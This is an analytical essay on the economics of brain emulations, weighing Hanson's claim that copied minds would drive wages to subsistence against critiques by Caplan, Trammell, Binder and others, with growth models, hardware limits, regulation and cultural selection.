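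These odds depend heavily on assumptions that many people make without noticing. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, an essay on the EA Forum, Trammell compares equations in which machines can produce everything without human help. The table below uses three of his equations, with the human workforce and the level of technology both set to 1. Capital now includes robots and computers.

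| How machines and people combine | Human wage, K = 100 | Human wage, K = 10,000 | Wages as a share of output, K = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines help people slightly: Y = (√K + √L)² | 11 | 101 | 1% |
| Machines replace people exactly: Y = K + L | 1 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Machines replace people exactly and the world gets crowded: Y = √(K + L) | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.005% |

Labor's share of output is tiny in every row, but human wages rise in the first, stay flat in the second and collapse in the third. Trammell thinks most people who expect robots to lower wages are picturing the third row without realizing that it assumes crowding. Similarly, if immigration doubles a country's workforce and its tools eventually double too, the original workers need not end up worse off. In a reply to the essay, Barnett agreed about the conditions under which wages would fall but thought those conditions were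 more likely to hold.

Wages can also fall without crowding if robots become so productive that investors stop buying tools for people. Trammell and Korinek model an economy in which robots run one sector and people use equipment in the other. If equipment earns a third of the income in the human sector, technology there must improve more than half as fast as robots do, or human wages fall. They also report a calculation by Korinek and Suh in which wages rise as automation spreads, then drop and stagnate at a low level. In his own essay, Trammell calls the estimate of that final level misguided because an equally reasonable way to set up the equations gives a different answer.

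People may also keep some tasks. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that perception and movement are easy for people but often take machines enormous computing power. If some essential physical tasks remain too expensive to automate, human labor keeps a positive share of income. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sports and religious services, where customers may want a human. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), total labor income near full automation depends on whether better tools for the remaining human tasks make up for the shrinking number of those tasks.

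None of this would raise an em's wages much. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that human wages converge to the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work. If that computing power rents for $40 an hour, a human doing the work can earn about $40 an hour and spend it on food and rent. An em doing the same work also earns $40 but owes $40 for its hardware. A higher or lower price for computing would move both wages in the same direction, but the em would stay at subsistence because its hardware bill would change by the same amount as its wage.

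So Hanson's claim about digital minds is safer than Barnett's claim about people, because it doesn't require innovation to end or land to become scarce. It requires only that people keep making copies for as long as pay exceeds the cost of running them. An em who owned its hardware would do better, but the extra income would come from its investment rather than its wages. Humans could likewise live well on dividends, government payments or charity even if their wages fell to almost nothing.

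### Clans and reluctant originals

Hanson assumes that ems have not organized to avoid competing with each other. As a reader on Overcoming Bias described the competition, any em who earns more than its computing costs loses its job to a similar em, perhaps one of its own copies, who will work for a cent less. But if clan members trust one another as much as Hanson expects, copies of the same person may be the workers least likely to undercut each other. In 1994 he suggested that some families of copies would centralize decisions about copying to control prices. A clan with a monopoly on some skill might charge $50 an hour for work that costs it $2.10.

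The pressure would then have to come from other clans. The monopoly clan in this example, with a thousand copies working 10,000 hours each, would earn about $479 million above its costs, and a rival could train a competitor for $1 million. The clan could threaten to cut its price to $2 as soon as a rival appeared, but customers could promise the rival their business in advance. Hanson told io9 that some ems would make themselves "open source", free for anyone to copy and ready for any task. One good open-source lawyer would limit what every other contract lawyer could charge.

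High prices seem most likely to last in small trades, and where a clan has knowledge its rivals cannot easily learn. Even then, the average member of the clan might not get richer, because the clan could spend the profit on making copies to work in other trades, where pay is low.

Reluctant originals are a smaller problem for Hanson, though his claim that a few willing ems are enough omits that those few must also be good at the job. Customers pay for work done rather than for time, so if a willing em accepts $2.10 an hour, one who insists on $10 must get almost five times as much done on the same hardware to compete. Few people at the top of a profession are that far ahead of the next best, though there may be exceptions in mathematics or the arts. Legal limits on copying could hold wages up more effectively than reluctance, because they would also restrain willing ems.

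### The historical evidence

Hanson writes in *The Age of Em* that subsistence wages applied to almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, in a passage that Caplan criticized on Econlib. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, a post by the Roman historian behind the blog ACOUP, disputes this picture. He accepts that if population grows exponentially and resources only linearly, poverty must eventually follow, but he denies that these premises fit most of the past.

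Malthus wrote when Britain's population had begun to grow unusually fast, because deaths had fallen and births had not. Earlier farming populations grew slowly, so it could take centuries to use up the gains from a new technique, and the process was usually interrupted by something like a plague or another invention that raised output again. World population has risen almost continuously since farming began, which suggests that it never settled at a ceiling. But the historian does find the kind of pressures Malthus described within particular regions. Wages often rose after a disaster, most clearly in Europe after the Black Death.

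This is a good objection to treating all of history as confirmation of Malthus. It weakens the argument about ems less, because much of it concerns how slowly peasants multiplied. A population that can double as fast as factories can supply it would use up any gain in output long before a plague or a new plow came along. No human population has ever been able to grow that quickly, so the historical record cannot show that copied minds would behave this way, and Hanson's case rests instead on the incentives to make copies.

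### Docile workers

Caplan, who is Hanson's colleague at George Mason, agrees that copying would make the Malthusian model apply at last. His quarrel is over who would be copied. In his review on Econlib he asked why ems would not mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint. Caplan (2016) later set out the reasoning in five steps:

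1. Most humans would not see ems as human, so the law would not protect them.
2. At the start, humans would control which brains to copy and where the copies woke up.
3. Apart from morals and law, the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that employers don't know what the workers are capable of.
4. Copying solves this problem. An owner can give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and threaten every other copy with pain unless it does as well.
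5. Human control would last, because kindness would cost more as the em economy grew and docile ems would not rebel.

He concluded that a large majority of ems would probably be slaves in practice, with little human personality.

Ems could not raise their wages by asking for more. As a reader on Overcoming Bias pointed out, competitive pay doesn't depend on what workers ask for, since ems must accept the market rate or nobody will run them. The reader was responding to Caplan's suggestion that employers would favor docile ems partly because they don't ask for much money. Caplan's prediction still matters a great deal for what these poor ems would be like. Hanson's *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, also on Overcoming Bias, quotes a reply in which Caplan said that if he was right, at least 90 percent of the details in *The Age of Em* were wrong.

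Hanson answered in *The Future of Slavery* on Overcoming Bias, after a quick review of the literature on the economics of slavery. Slave owners tended to use full control, backed by pain, for simple work such as rowing galleys or picking cotton. They gave more freedom to slaves whose work required judgment, and sometimes let them keep part of what they earned. Hanson expects most em jobs to be complex. An investor who pays for a copy can get the money back through an ordinary debt, as in the story of the contract lawyer, without constantly giving orders. He also points out that the first scans would destroy the original brain, and high earners would not volunteer for that if they expected to wake up as slaves.

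Hanson's historical evidence needs some caution. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that some statements in the review were wrong and others were disputable. Hanson also concedes that supply would not limit slavery among ems. If the law allowed it, copies of a single enslaved worker could fill every job where slavery was profitable.

His better argument, which he made to io9, is that slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence. A reader on Overcoming Bias calculated that if an em earns only 0.1 percent more than it costs, an owner who spends that much on watching it has nothing left. Supervision could also be difficult. Peter McCluskey noted in a comment on Caplan's post that if a human checked on ordinary em workers once a day, they would experience three or four years between checks, like sailors on a very long voyage.

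But this argument applies only after wages have fallen. At first, an em lawyer might cost $2 an hour to run while human lawyers still charged $100, so an owner would have a strong incentive to try to keep the difference. Caplan's second step concerns this early period. Hanson makes a good case that a mature em economy would have little use for slavery, but he relies on volunteers and existing laws to keep slavery from becoming established early on.

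### Poverty without hunger

A peasant at subsistence lives close to hunger because his income mainly has to buy food. An em has to buy energy and hardware instead, and having less of these need not hurt. If its income halves, an em can halve its costs by running at half speed, though it may then struggle to keep up with its colleagues. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expects ems that can no longer earn enough to support themselves to be erased, though savings or a willing supporter might prevent this.

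Comfort would also be cheap. Hanson told io9 that ems in virtual reality need never experience physical pain, hunger or disease, and that spectacular surroundings would cost little compared with running an em's brain. In the book, he adds that poverty carries less shame where almost everyone is poor. The historian at ACOUP similarly argues that two peasant families could both be at a Malthusian limit, eating the same 3,000 calories a day, and yet one could live better than the other. One family might have a thatched hut and no pottery, while the other has a terracotta roof and clean water from an aqueduct.

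Caplan replied that even if ems never needed to suffer, their owners might make them suffer as a threat. Hanson had argued that pain probably doesn't work well in advanced jobs, since employers hardly ever use it today. Caplan objected that free workers would quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit, worked hard because they feared execution. In *Caplan on Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that slaves under Stalin and Hitler were not known for high productivity, and that the few hundred most productive people alive today are a better guide to what would motivate ems.

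Caplan is right that how employers treat free workers reveals little about how owners would treat workers who cannot leave. But one group of frightened scientists is weak evidence that terror improves difficult work in general. The wage doesn't determine how an em would be treated, because a pleasant virtual room and a painful one could cost almost the same to run. Its treatment would depend mainly on who controlled it, and whether its life was worth living is a separate question.

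## How fast the population could grow, and on what conditions

Extra copies can push wages down only as fast as somebody makes them. Population size also matters for the argument about culture, since a few thousand digital minds among eight billion humans could hardly form many rival societies. In 1994 Hanson wrote that the population would explode only if copying was fast, cheap and painless, and if enough ems wanted copies, could pay for them and faced no law against making them. His later work also relies on factories being able to expand the supply of hardware and energy, investors getting their money back, and the economy having work for the newcomers.

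### Making a copy and paying for it

Speed is the easiest condition to meet, because copies arrive already trained. AI already works this way. Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that companies can copy and deploy software almost instantly but must build every robot from parts. Fear of theft could slow ems down. Hanson warned that if pirates stole one copy of an em, millions of enslaved copies might end up in hidden places. He thought ems might therefore avoid traveling as data and keep their minds inside skulls that self-destruct when anyone breaks in. Such precautions would make copying harder, but the number of computers would still limit the population.

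The cost of a copied mind has two parts, scanning and hardware. Scanning a brain might be very expensive, but each original needs to be scanned only once. Hanson thought a high scanning cost would slow the displacement of human workers without preventing it. It would mostly affect who got copied, because billions of copies of the first few dozen scanned minds might fill nearly every job. Hardware costs matter more because every copy needs hardware to run on. As long as a computer able to run a mind costs more than the human labor it would replace, nobody will build one for work, and the population won't grow.

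If copying left ems confused or miserable, most would refuse it, though a few willing originals would still be enough for the population to grow. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that strong competition would need about 1,000 scanned humans and about 1,000 useful ways of adjusting a mind. With fewer volunteers, growth would slow mainly in trades that none of them did well.

Whoever pays for a copy's hardware must also get the money back. Hanson's 1998 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* allows for either a debt that the copy repays or ownership of the copy. Lending breaks down if copies can default without consequences. In 1994 Hanson suggested that lenders could refuse any em whose clan had deliberately defaulted, or lend to the clan as a whole, though the law would have to permit this. Without loans or owners, ems would have to buy hardware out of savings, and those earning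 subsistence wages would have almost none. Population growth would then depend on what richer ems and donors chose to fund.

Investors also take longer to recover their money as wages fall. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour. The owner recovers the robot's price in six weeks. If competition cut the wage to $3 an hour, that would take about fourteen months, even without counting electricity.

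### The 1998 model

Hanson's 1998 paper turns these ideas into a model of the whole economy. Output, Y, depends on four things:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

As in Barnett's equation, A is technology and L is labor, but ordinary computers, M, are now separate from all other capital, K. Labor is L = H + U, where H is human work and U is the work of machines intelligent enough to replace humans. Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. These add up to 0.77, so doubling labor and both kinds of capital multiplies output by only about 1.7. Trammell and Korinek restate the model with land as the fixed input.

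Hanson assumed that the human population grows by 1.5 percent a year and general technology by 1 percent, while computer prices halve every two years. At first, computers are too expensive to replace people, and wages rise with output per person. Eventually computers become cheap enough for investors to build machine workers. Investors then divide their money between machine workers and ordinary computers so that both earn the same return. From that point, wages fall as fast as computer prices, about 35 percent a year.

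The growth rate of output before and after this change is:

- before: (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3 percent
- after: (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45 percent

The 0.347 is the yearly rate at which computers get cheaper. In the second line, its weight rises from γ to α + γ because computers do the work of people as well as their own. This shortens the time output takes to double from 16 years to 18 months.

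Hanson gives a formula for the growth of the machine population but no figure. Total wages are a constant fraction of output, so if output grows 45 percent a year and the wage falls 35 percent, the number of workers must grow 45 + 35 = 80 percent a year. These rates compound continuously, so the population would double in a little over ten months. At that pace, one million minds would become eight billion in about eleven years.

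The eleven-year estimate is for minds that start as a small group and grow at the long-run rate. Taken literally, the model implies much faster growth, because the 80 percent growth rate applies to human and machine labor together and investors can build any amount of capital instantly. Eight billion machine workers would then join the eight billion humans within about ten months.

In the next table, one assumption changes at a time. Hanson published the output figures in the first two rows, and the rest follow from his equations.

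| Assumption | Output growth per year | Output doubles in | Minds double in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's parameters | 45% | 18 months | 10 months |
| Some jobs stay human | 31% | 27 months | 13 months |
| Computer prices halve every four years | 25% | 34 months | 20 months |
| Law sets a fixed minimum wage | 7% | 9 years | 9 years |
| Computer prices stop falling | 4% | 16 years | 16 years |

Nearly all the acceleration comes from computers getting cheaper. In the last row, machines can do every job, yet the economy grows no faster than before, because each additional mind costs as much as the previous one but adds less to output. Growth can also be much faster than in the first row, with output doubling in less than six months if the three exponents are a fifth higher.

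Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with experience. In that version, shifting less than one percentage point of output from human labor to computers cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and a slightly larger shift makes growth accelerate without limit. The model gives good reason to expect much faster growth while computers keep getting cheaper, but its doubling times are sensitive to parameters that nobody knows precisely.

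The model also leaves out wear, factory delays and a separate price for energy. A constant rate of wear or a fixed delay would not change the model's long-run growth rate, which comes from falling computer prices. But both would raise the return that a machine must earn, so machine workers would appear later, and delays would slow the first few years considerably. Fast growth also requires a lot of saving. If investors wanted a return of 50 percent a year, in the model they would have to reinvest about 70 percent of output, but Binder estimates that people now consume about four-fifths of it.

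Hanson told io9 that ems would lose their mental flexibility after perhaps several centuries of experience, and that the typical office em might run a thousand times faster than a human. Such an em would live through 200 years in about ten weeks. A younger copy from storage could then take over the hardware, so mostly experience would be lost. Speed also affects what the population figures mean, because they measure the amount of work done rather than the number of ems. Eight million ems running at a thousand times human speed could do the work of eight billion people.

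### Chips, memory and electricity

The total computing capacity of the world's AI chips is already growing faster than the population of minds in Hanson's model, which grows 2.2-fold a year. According to Epoch AI, capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling roughly every seven months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that it tripled in 2025. There are signs that growth is slowing. The capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. If additions keep growing at that rate, total capacity will eventually grow 2.5-fold a year too, which is still slightly faster than the model's population.

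Part of this speed comes from starting small. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI's computers drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, while their computing capacity rose about 17-fold. An industry can grow this fast by taking chips, electricity and money from other uses, but only until it takes most of them.

Nobody knows how much hardware a human-level AI or an em would need. In a 1994 illustration, Hanson assumed 10^15 instructions a second and 10^15 bits of fast memory. Nvidia's H100 chip performs very roughly 10^15 simple operations a second, so on speed alone one chip might run one em. By January 2026 the world had computing power equal to more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, so on speed alone it might run more than 15 million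 ems. But 10^15 bits is 125 terabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one em would fill the memory of more than 1,500 chips. If other chips have the same ratio of memory to computing power, the whole stock would hold fewer than 10,000 ems.

Electricity is a constraint even if one chip is enough to run a mind. The Decoder puts the chips' combined demand at more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. That is at least 670 watts per chip, so eight billion minds would use about a thousand times as much electricity as the city. Better hardware could reduce this. Hanson's 1994 essay describes an em running at 260 times human speed on 16 watts, which is about ten thousand times less energy for the same amount of thinking. But that figure relies on a design for nanomechanical computers that nobody can yet build.

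OpenAI's recent growth suggests a more modest improvement in computing per watt of about a third each year, since its computing power quadrupled annually while its power use tripled. Binder estimates that if robots did the building, the electricity supply would double in about four years and double again in another two. Once digital minds used most of the world's electricity, their numbers could double every 13 to 18 months at these rates. If chips stopped improving, doubling would take two to four years.

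The price of energy matters as well as the quantity. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects ems to spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting hardware. Suppose each costs $1 an hour, and the price of hardware halves every two years while energy and cooling stay at $1. The cost of running a mind then falls from $2 an hour to $1.50 after two years and $1.25 after four, but never below $1. Growth would slow toward the rate in the last row of the table.

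Today's AI agents seem to cost less to run than people are paid for similar work. At the task length where each is most economical, several agents from 2024 and 2025 cost between about 40 cents and $40 an hour, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that hourly costs may be rising exponentially for the most capable models. Redwood Research disputes this and found that successive leading models have not become more expensive relative to the humans they replace. The length of task that AI could complete grew almost as fast even when spending was limited to one thirty-second of the human cost. But these prices are for particular tasks, and a mind that could do nearly every job might cost much more to run.

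### Factories that build factories

More minds require more chip plants and power stations, which take time to build. Hanson expects an em economy to double every month or even every few weeks. In *The Age of Em*, he bases this on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in goods, and on a historical trend in which each economic era grew faster than the one before. Neither basis is very strong. A factory that can produce its own weight in machinery within weeks still needs mines, buildings and power stations to supply it. Hanson reported in 1998 that the historical trend gave a median date of around 2025 for the economy to start doubling every one or two years. He stressed the uncertainty, but 2025 has passed without such a change.

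Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic organization Coefficient Giving, includes the whole supply chain. He starts from US government tables for 2017 that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with the machines and buildings each one uses. He replaces the human workers with robots and computer chips, and calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. Output would double about once a year without any new technology. Doubling would take 20 months if people consumed half of the output, and closer to two years if the economy gave up fossil fuels.

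Construction delays slow this growth only moderately. In *part 1* of a longer series, Binder assumes a delay of six months for buildings and about five weeks for equipment. *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* gives a resulting growth rate of 63 percent a year, or 68 percent when each industry has its own delay. In both cases the economy doubles in about a year.

In Binder's model, growth can be fast even if computers don't get cheaper, whereas Hanson's model requires cheaper computers. Hanson assumes that some input, such as land, is fixed, so each extra machine adds less output. Binder assumes that all industries can expand together, and he argues that it would be a long time before raw materials held them back, because mining is only about 1 percent of output. Trammell and Korinek note that without a fixed input, growth in Hanson's model would keep accelerating as technology improved.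 Binder's assumption seems more realistic for the first few doublings, since natural resources now earn a small share of income. Land and energy would matter more after many doublings.

The first doubling would be slower, because Binder's yearly figure applies to an economy that already has its robots. He expects total production to take several years to double from today's starting point. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Parts are also scarce. Even if robot makers bought every precision reducer, a gear that lowers a motor's speed to increase its turning force, they could make only about 500,000 robots a year. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries.

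Denain and Rivière, who assume that people build the robots, think production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged at the end of 2027. *The industrial explosion* argues that AI could first raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers better and moving more people into manual work. The number of robots in the world last took six years to double, but the essay tentatively suggests that robots able to build more robots could double their number in about a year.

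Chip factories are another possible bottleneck. A commenter on *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* notes that many people expect slow growth in chip production to hold back the rest of the economy. The post's author replies that chips are a small part of the physical capital required, and that a larger chip industry could make up for long delays. This may be right for an economy that mainly makes steel, machines and buildings, but it is less reassuring for one full of ems, because the 1994 illustration would require more than 1,500 of today's chips for each worker.

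### Work for the newcomers

Copies will pay for themselves only if they can find work. A second version of Hanson's 1998 model ranks jobs by how much better humans are at them than computers, and computers take over the jobs with the smallest human advantage first. Suppose the human advantage is three times as large for a job three-quarters of the way up the ranking as for one a quarter of the way up. Computers could then go from doing 25 percent of jobs to 75 percent in four years, if their prices halve every two years and output per human grows by 22 percent a year.

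The table row where some jobs stay human assumes that customers keep spending about 5 percent of output on human labor, which slows growth but does not stop it. Binder does not see tasks that machines cannot do as a serious obstacle either. He argues that if humans must still do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers, because people who lose other jobs can take up the remaining tasks. At one doubling a year, production would reach that limit in a little over four years, but Binder expects somebody to have automated those tasks by then.

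In a preliminary paper on automation, Jones and Tonetti argue that even when rapidly improving machines do most of the work, output depends on the tasks that people still do, and people improve slowly. A shortage of people limits output less in Hanson's equation, because extra machines can always make up for it, though with diminishing returns. Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers may change, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how fast automation is proceeding. The remaining human tasks would limit output more with AIs that have gaps in their abilities than with ems, who could do any job that doesn't require a biological human.

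### Licenses, minimum wages and taxes

Even governments that cared about digital minds would have reasons to limit copying. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider minds with stronger claims to resources and influence than any human has. Part of the difficulty, as *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* explains, is that such minds could far outnumber humans because they take much less time to create.

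If a state paid each mind a fixed benefit that at first cost 1 percent of output in total, the same benefit would cost 32 percent ten years later in the 1998 model, where minds outgrow output by 35 percent a year. Elections would have a similar problem, because a clan could make more copies of itself before a vote. In 1994 Hanson conceded that "one man, one vote" might need substantial changes, and *The Age of Em* considers weighting votes by how fast an em runs. It would be hard for a state to give digital minds the full rights of citizens and also let them multiply freely.

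Copying licenses would limit the population directly. Each license would be worth the difference between what a mind earns and what it costs to run. If the state issued few licenses, this difference and the reward for making illegal copies would both grow as computers got cheaper.

A minimum wage would limit numbers indirectly. In the 1998 model, if the minimum wage kept the same purchasing power, employers would add workers only as fast as output grew, and workforce growth would fall from 80 percent a year to about 7 percent. Hanson told io9 that such laws could raise em wages. But he thought that the further they raised pay above the market rate, the more eagerly businesspeople would evade them by using hidden copies of themselves. He thought preventing this might require "draconian" enforcement.

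If politicians felt they had to act, Hanson wanted them to tax ems and copies and compensate those who lost out. He argued that total wealth would grow faster with ems than without them, so everyone could gain. In his 1998 model, a tax that doubled the cost of each digital worker would leave about a quarter as many at any given date, but their numbers would grow at the same rate and be less than two years behind those without the tax. In a footnote to the 1994 essay, he notes that if every copy counts as a person, the tax takes money from the poor and gives it to the relatively rich.

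Limits on computing power might be easier to enforce than limits on copying. *The Age of Em* says that strong global coordination could control copying but would need surveillance that is hard to manage. A copied file is easy to hide, but a large population needs buildings full of chips, which use a lot of power. OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes, according to Epoch AI. Unless hardware became far more efficient, billions of illegal minds could not escape notice, though a few hundred might.

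### Whether one permissive country would be enough

Hanson doubts that national limits would last. In 1994 he argued that without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only delay ems until another country developed them. He later told io9 that the few places with em-friendly rules would soon dominate the world. Binder makes the same argument about robots. If one American state bans them, the factories move to a neighboring state, and if the United States gives them up, China gains a much larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from starting. Forethought's interview with Binder, *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, also covers his reasons for thinking that competition makes restraint unstable.

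The 1998 model shows how strong this pressure could become. Suppose a country with 1 percent of world output allows digital workers and grows by 45 percent a year, while the rest of the world bans them and grows by 4.3 percent. The permissive country would produce as much as everyone else combined after about eleven years.

This assumes that the country can get the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, with Google's and Amazon's making up much of the remainder. All three companies are American, so the US government could do a lot to slow such a country down. Binder mentions that it has already imposed temporary export controls on Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, days after its release. Other countries would also have several years to respond before the permissive one caught up. Competition would probably defeat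 a limit that one ordinary country set for itself, but a limit backed by the countries that control chip production could last much longer, until others learned to make good chips.

Hanson argued that delay would make the transition more unequal and more dangerous, because computers would keep improving while the ban lasted. If their prices halved every two years, hardware would cost one thirty-second of its original price after a ten-year ban, and the population could then grow much more suddenly. The first few ems could also run fast from the start and gain experience that later ones might never match. Hanson did not consider that governments might use the delay to prepare.

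Some people want to limit reproduction because limits would weaken selection. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, Hanson describes critics who see little value in lives at subsistence and want strong limits on the reproduction of everything. He objects that they seem committed to cultural drift, whatever the consequences. A minimum wage could give these critics much of what they want even if the population kept growing, because minds that earned well above their running costs could afford to keep wasteful customs.

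## What a subsistence economy of copies would select for

Hanson counts on poverty to rid digital minds of wasteful customs, because a poor society cannot afford many of them. But even when nobody can afford a custom, nobody may be able to drop it alone. How poverty affects shared norms depends on whether single minds, copy clans, firms or whole societies fail when the money runs out.

### Same norms, different lawyers

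Suppose every contract lawyer in an em society begins each deal with a long exchange of courtesies that takes up a fifth of her working time. Clients distrust any lawyer who skips it. Copies of Ada and copies of Ben each start with half the work. Ada drafts contracts slightly faster, and pay barely covers the cost of hardware, so Ben's copies soon cannot pay their bills. After a few rounds of copying, nearly every lawyer is a copy of Ada. Despite this harsh competition, the courtesies still take up a fifth of everyone's time, because a copy who dropped them alone would lose her clients.

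A second society might have lawyers who skip the courtesies. If an hour of legal work sells for $2.50, an hour of hardware earns $2 in the first society and $2.50 in the second. The second society can outbid the first for every computer, so the first loses members and its custom becomes less common.

Selection can therefore act on the custom only if societies differ in it. *Applying a cultural multilevel selection framework*, a study of 44 practices among California winegrowers, measures such differences with cultural F_ST, the share of a trait's variation that lies between groups. If both em societies had the same mix of Adas and Bens, F_ST would be zero for drafting speed, because all the variation would lie within each society, and one for the courtesies, which would vary only between societies.

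Competition among clans can still change norms indirectly. If Adas dislike courtesies, a society of Adas may agree to abolish them. But the courtesies would disappear because of Ada's tastes, and a useful custom she disliked could disappear the same way. Successful clans can also harm the society around them. Vallinder points out that close cooperation within a small group, such as nepotism, can damage cooperation in the larger group around it. Adas who always hired other Adas might prosper while their society's contracts got worse.

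### Famine and disease without bodies

Hanson has described two ways poverty might affect whole cultures. In July 2024 he emphasized ruin, writing on Overcoming Bias that minds on subsistence wages "could succumb to poverty, disease, and war" as easily as our ancestors did several centuries ago. A reader asked whether these problems, especially disease, wouldn't be easy to prevent in a virtual world.

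Ems would not face literal hunger or infection, but they could face software equivalents. A jump in the price of electricity or computers could act like a famine. Ems with savings would pay more or run more slowly, and the rest would have to stop. A malicious program, or a hidden flaw in a popular mind, could act like a disease. Copying would make both more dangerous, because whatever breaks one copy probably breaks every copy. Backups would reduce the damage. An em that cannot pay might be kept in storage, but its customs would have no influence while it was there.

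It is less clear that whole societies would be ruined together. A village starved together because everyone ate from the same harvest, but an em who falls behind on the rent can lose its computer while its neighbors keep theirs. Poverty selects among societies' customs only to the extent that the members of each society succeed or fail together, perhaps because they share debts, a power supply or an army.

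Some customs can also spread without anyone's ruin. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* compares two innovations among rival groups of lobstermen. Neighbors can see a radio antenna on a boat and copy it, but good bookkeeping is hidden from them and may spread only because groups that never learn it fail. Ruin matters most for customs that outsiders can't see, or can see but would hate to adopt.

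### Clan wars in New Guinea

In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) tested the idea of selection through group failure against evidence from New Guinea, where war often destroyed clans. Turchin reports their figures in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Among the Mae Enga, 18 percent of clans disappeared in a 25-year generation. Across the peoples studied, the rate ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 percent, with a median of 16.7. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* gives their estimate as 10 percent.

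Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002) explain in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* that most members of the defeated clans survived, fled and joined other clans. If newcomers adopt the customs of the majority, and neighbors punish those who don't, the winners' culture can absorb them without changing much. This also helps answer the reader who doubted that software could fall ill, because an em society could go bankrupt and its members could look for work elsewhere without anyone being erased.

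These rates give a rough estimate of how long a useful custom would take to spread from a tenth of all clans to nine-tenths. If clans with the custom never fail, clans without it fail at a rate e per generation, and the survivors split to fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers, then the ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e) each generation. This ratio must rise 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1, which takes ln 81 / −ln(1 − e) generations.

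| Clans without the custom that fail per generation | Time to spread | Time if everyone lived 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 6,800 years | 7 years |
| 10% | 1,040 years | 1 year |
| 16.7% | 600 years | 7 months |
| 31.3% | 290 years | 3.5 months |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 160 years | 2 months |

Even 600 years is optimistic, because no real custom prevents every defeat. A custom that only halved the risk of failure would take about 1,150 years to spread. Richerson and colleagues also acknowledge that the New Guinea records contained little information about which customs the fighting might have favored. They find a clearer case in southern Sudan, where marriage payments helped the Nuer hold together larger tribes than the neighboring Dinka did. The Nuer could field more fighters as a result, and they expanded rapidly into Dinka territory in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

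Turchin raises a more serious problem for Hanson's argument. New Guinea's cultures hardly ever died out, even though its clans often did. By one estimate, war killed 35 percent of Mae Enga men, yet the island still has more than a thousand languages. Mountains and forest kept the fighting local, so the clans, like Ada and Ben, mostly destroyed others that spoke the same language and shared much of the same culture.

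Turchin contrasts mountainous New Guinea with the Eurasian steppe, where one people after another spread across thousands of kilometers. A network on which digital minds can move anywhere within seconds looks more like the steppe. A strong culture might therefore spread quickly, but afterwards there would be fewer rivals to test it.

Two computer models suggest that harsher conditions do not always produce better culture. In *High Selection Pressure Promotes Increase in Cumulative Adaptive Culture*, stronger selection steadily increased the number of cultural traits each person had, as long as groups were isolated. When neighboring groups mixed, the gains stopped once selection reached a certain strength, and then partly reversed. In *Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity*, which covers traits that neither help nor harm their carriers, frequent local extinction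 reduced both cultural diversity and the rate at which changes accumulated. The ruin of a group could destroy its promising experiments along with its bad customs.

### Why speed is not enough

In the last column of the table, digital minds look far better at this than we are, but a custom also has to survive inside a society while it spreads. Suppose a society has a 1 percent chance of abandoning the custom each year, for reasons unrelated to success. The chance that it lasts 600 years is then about one in 400. If everyone lives a thousand times faster, those 600 years pass in seven months, but the chance is still one in 400 because the society also abandons customs a thousand times faster.

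Hanson doesn't expect digital minds to be less prone to drift than humans, so their advantage would have to come from stronger selection per year of experience. In the hypothetical row where half the societies without the custom fail each generation, the custom needs to last only 160 years, and its chance of lasting that long rises to one in five. Poverty might cause failure rates that high, but nobody has estimated failure rates for digital minds.

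Running minds faster can even weaken selection where growth depends on new hardware. If factories double the supply of computers once a year, an em running at a thousand times human speed experiences a thousand years of arguments, fashions and changes of mind for each doubling. Successful societies would have to grow mainly by taking over computers that others could no longer afford. This could happen quickly if most minds rented their hardware by the hour, but slowly if they owned it.

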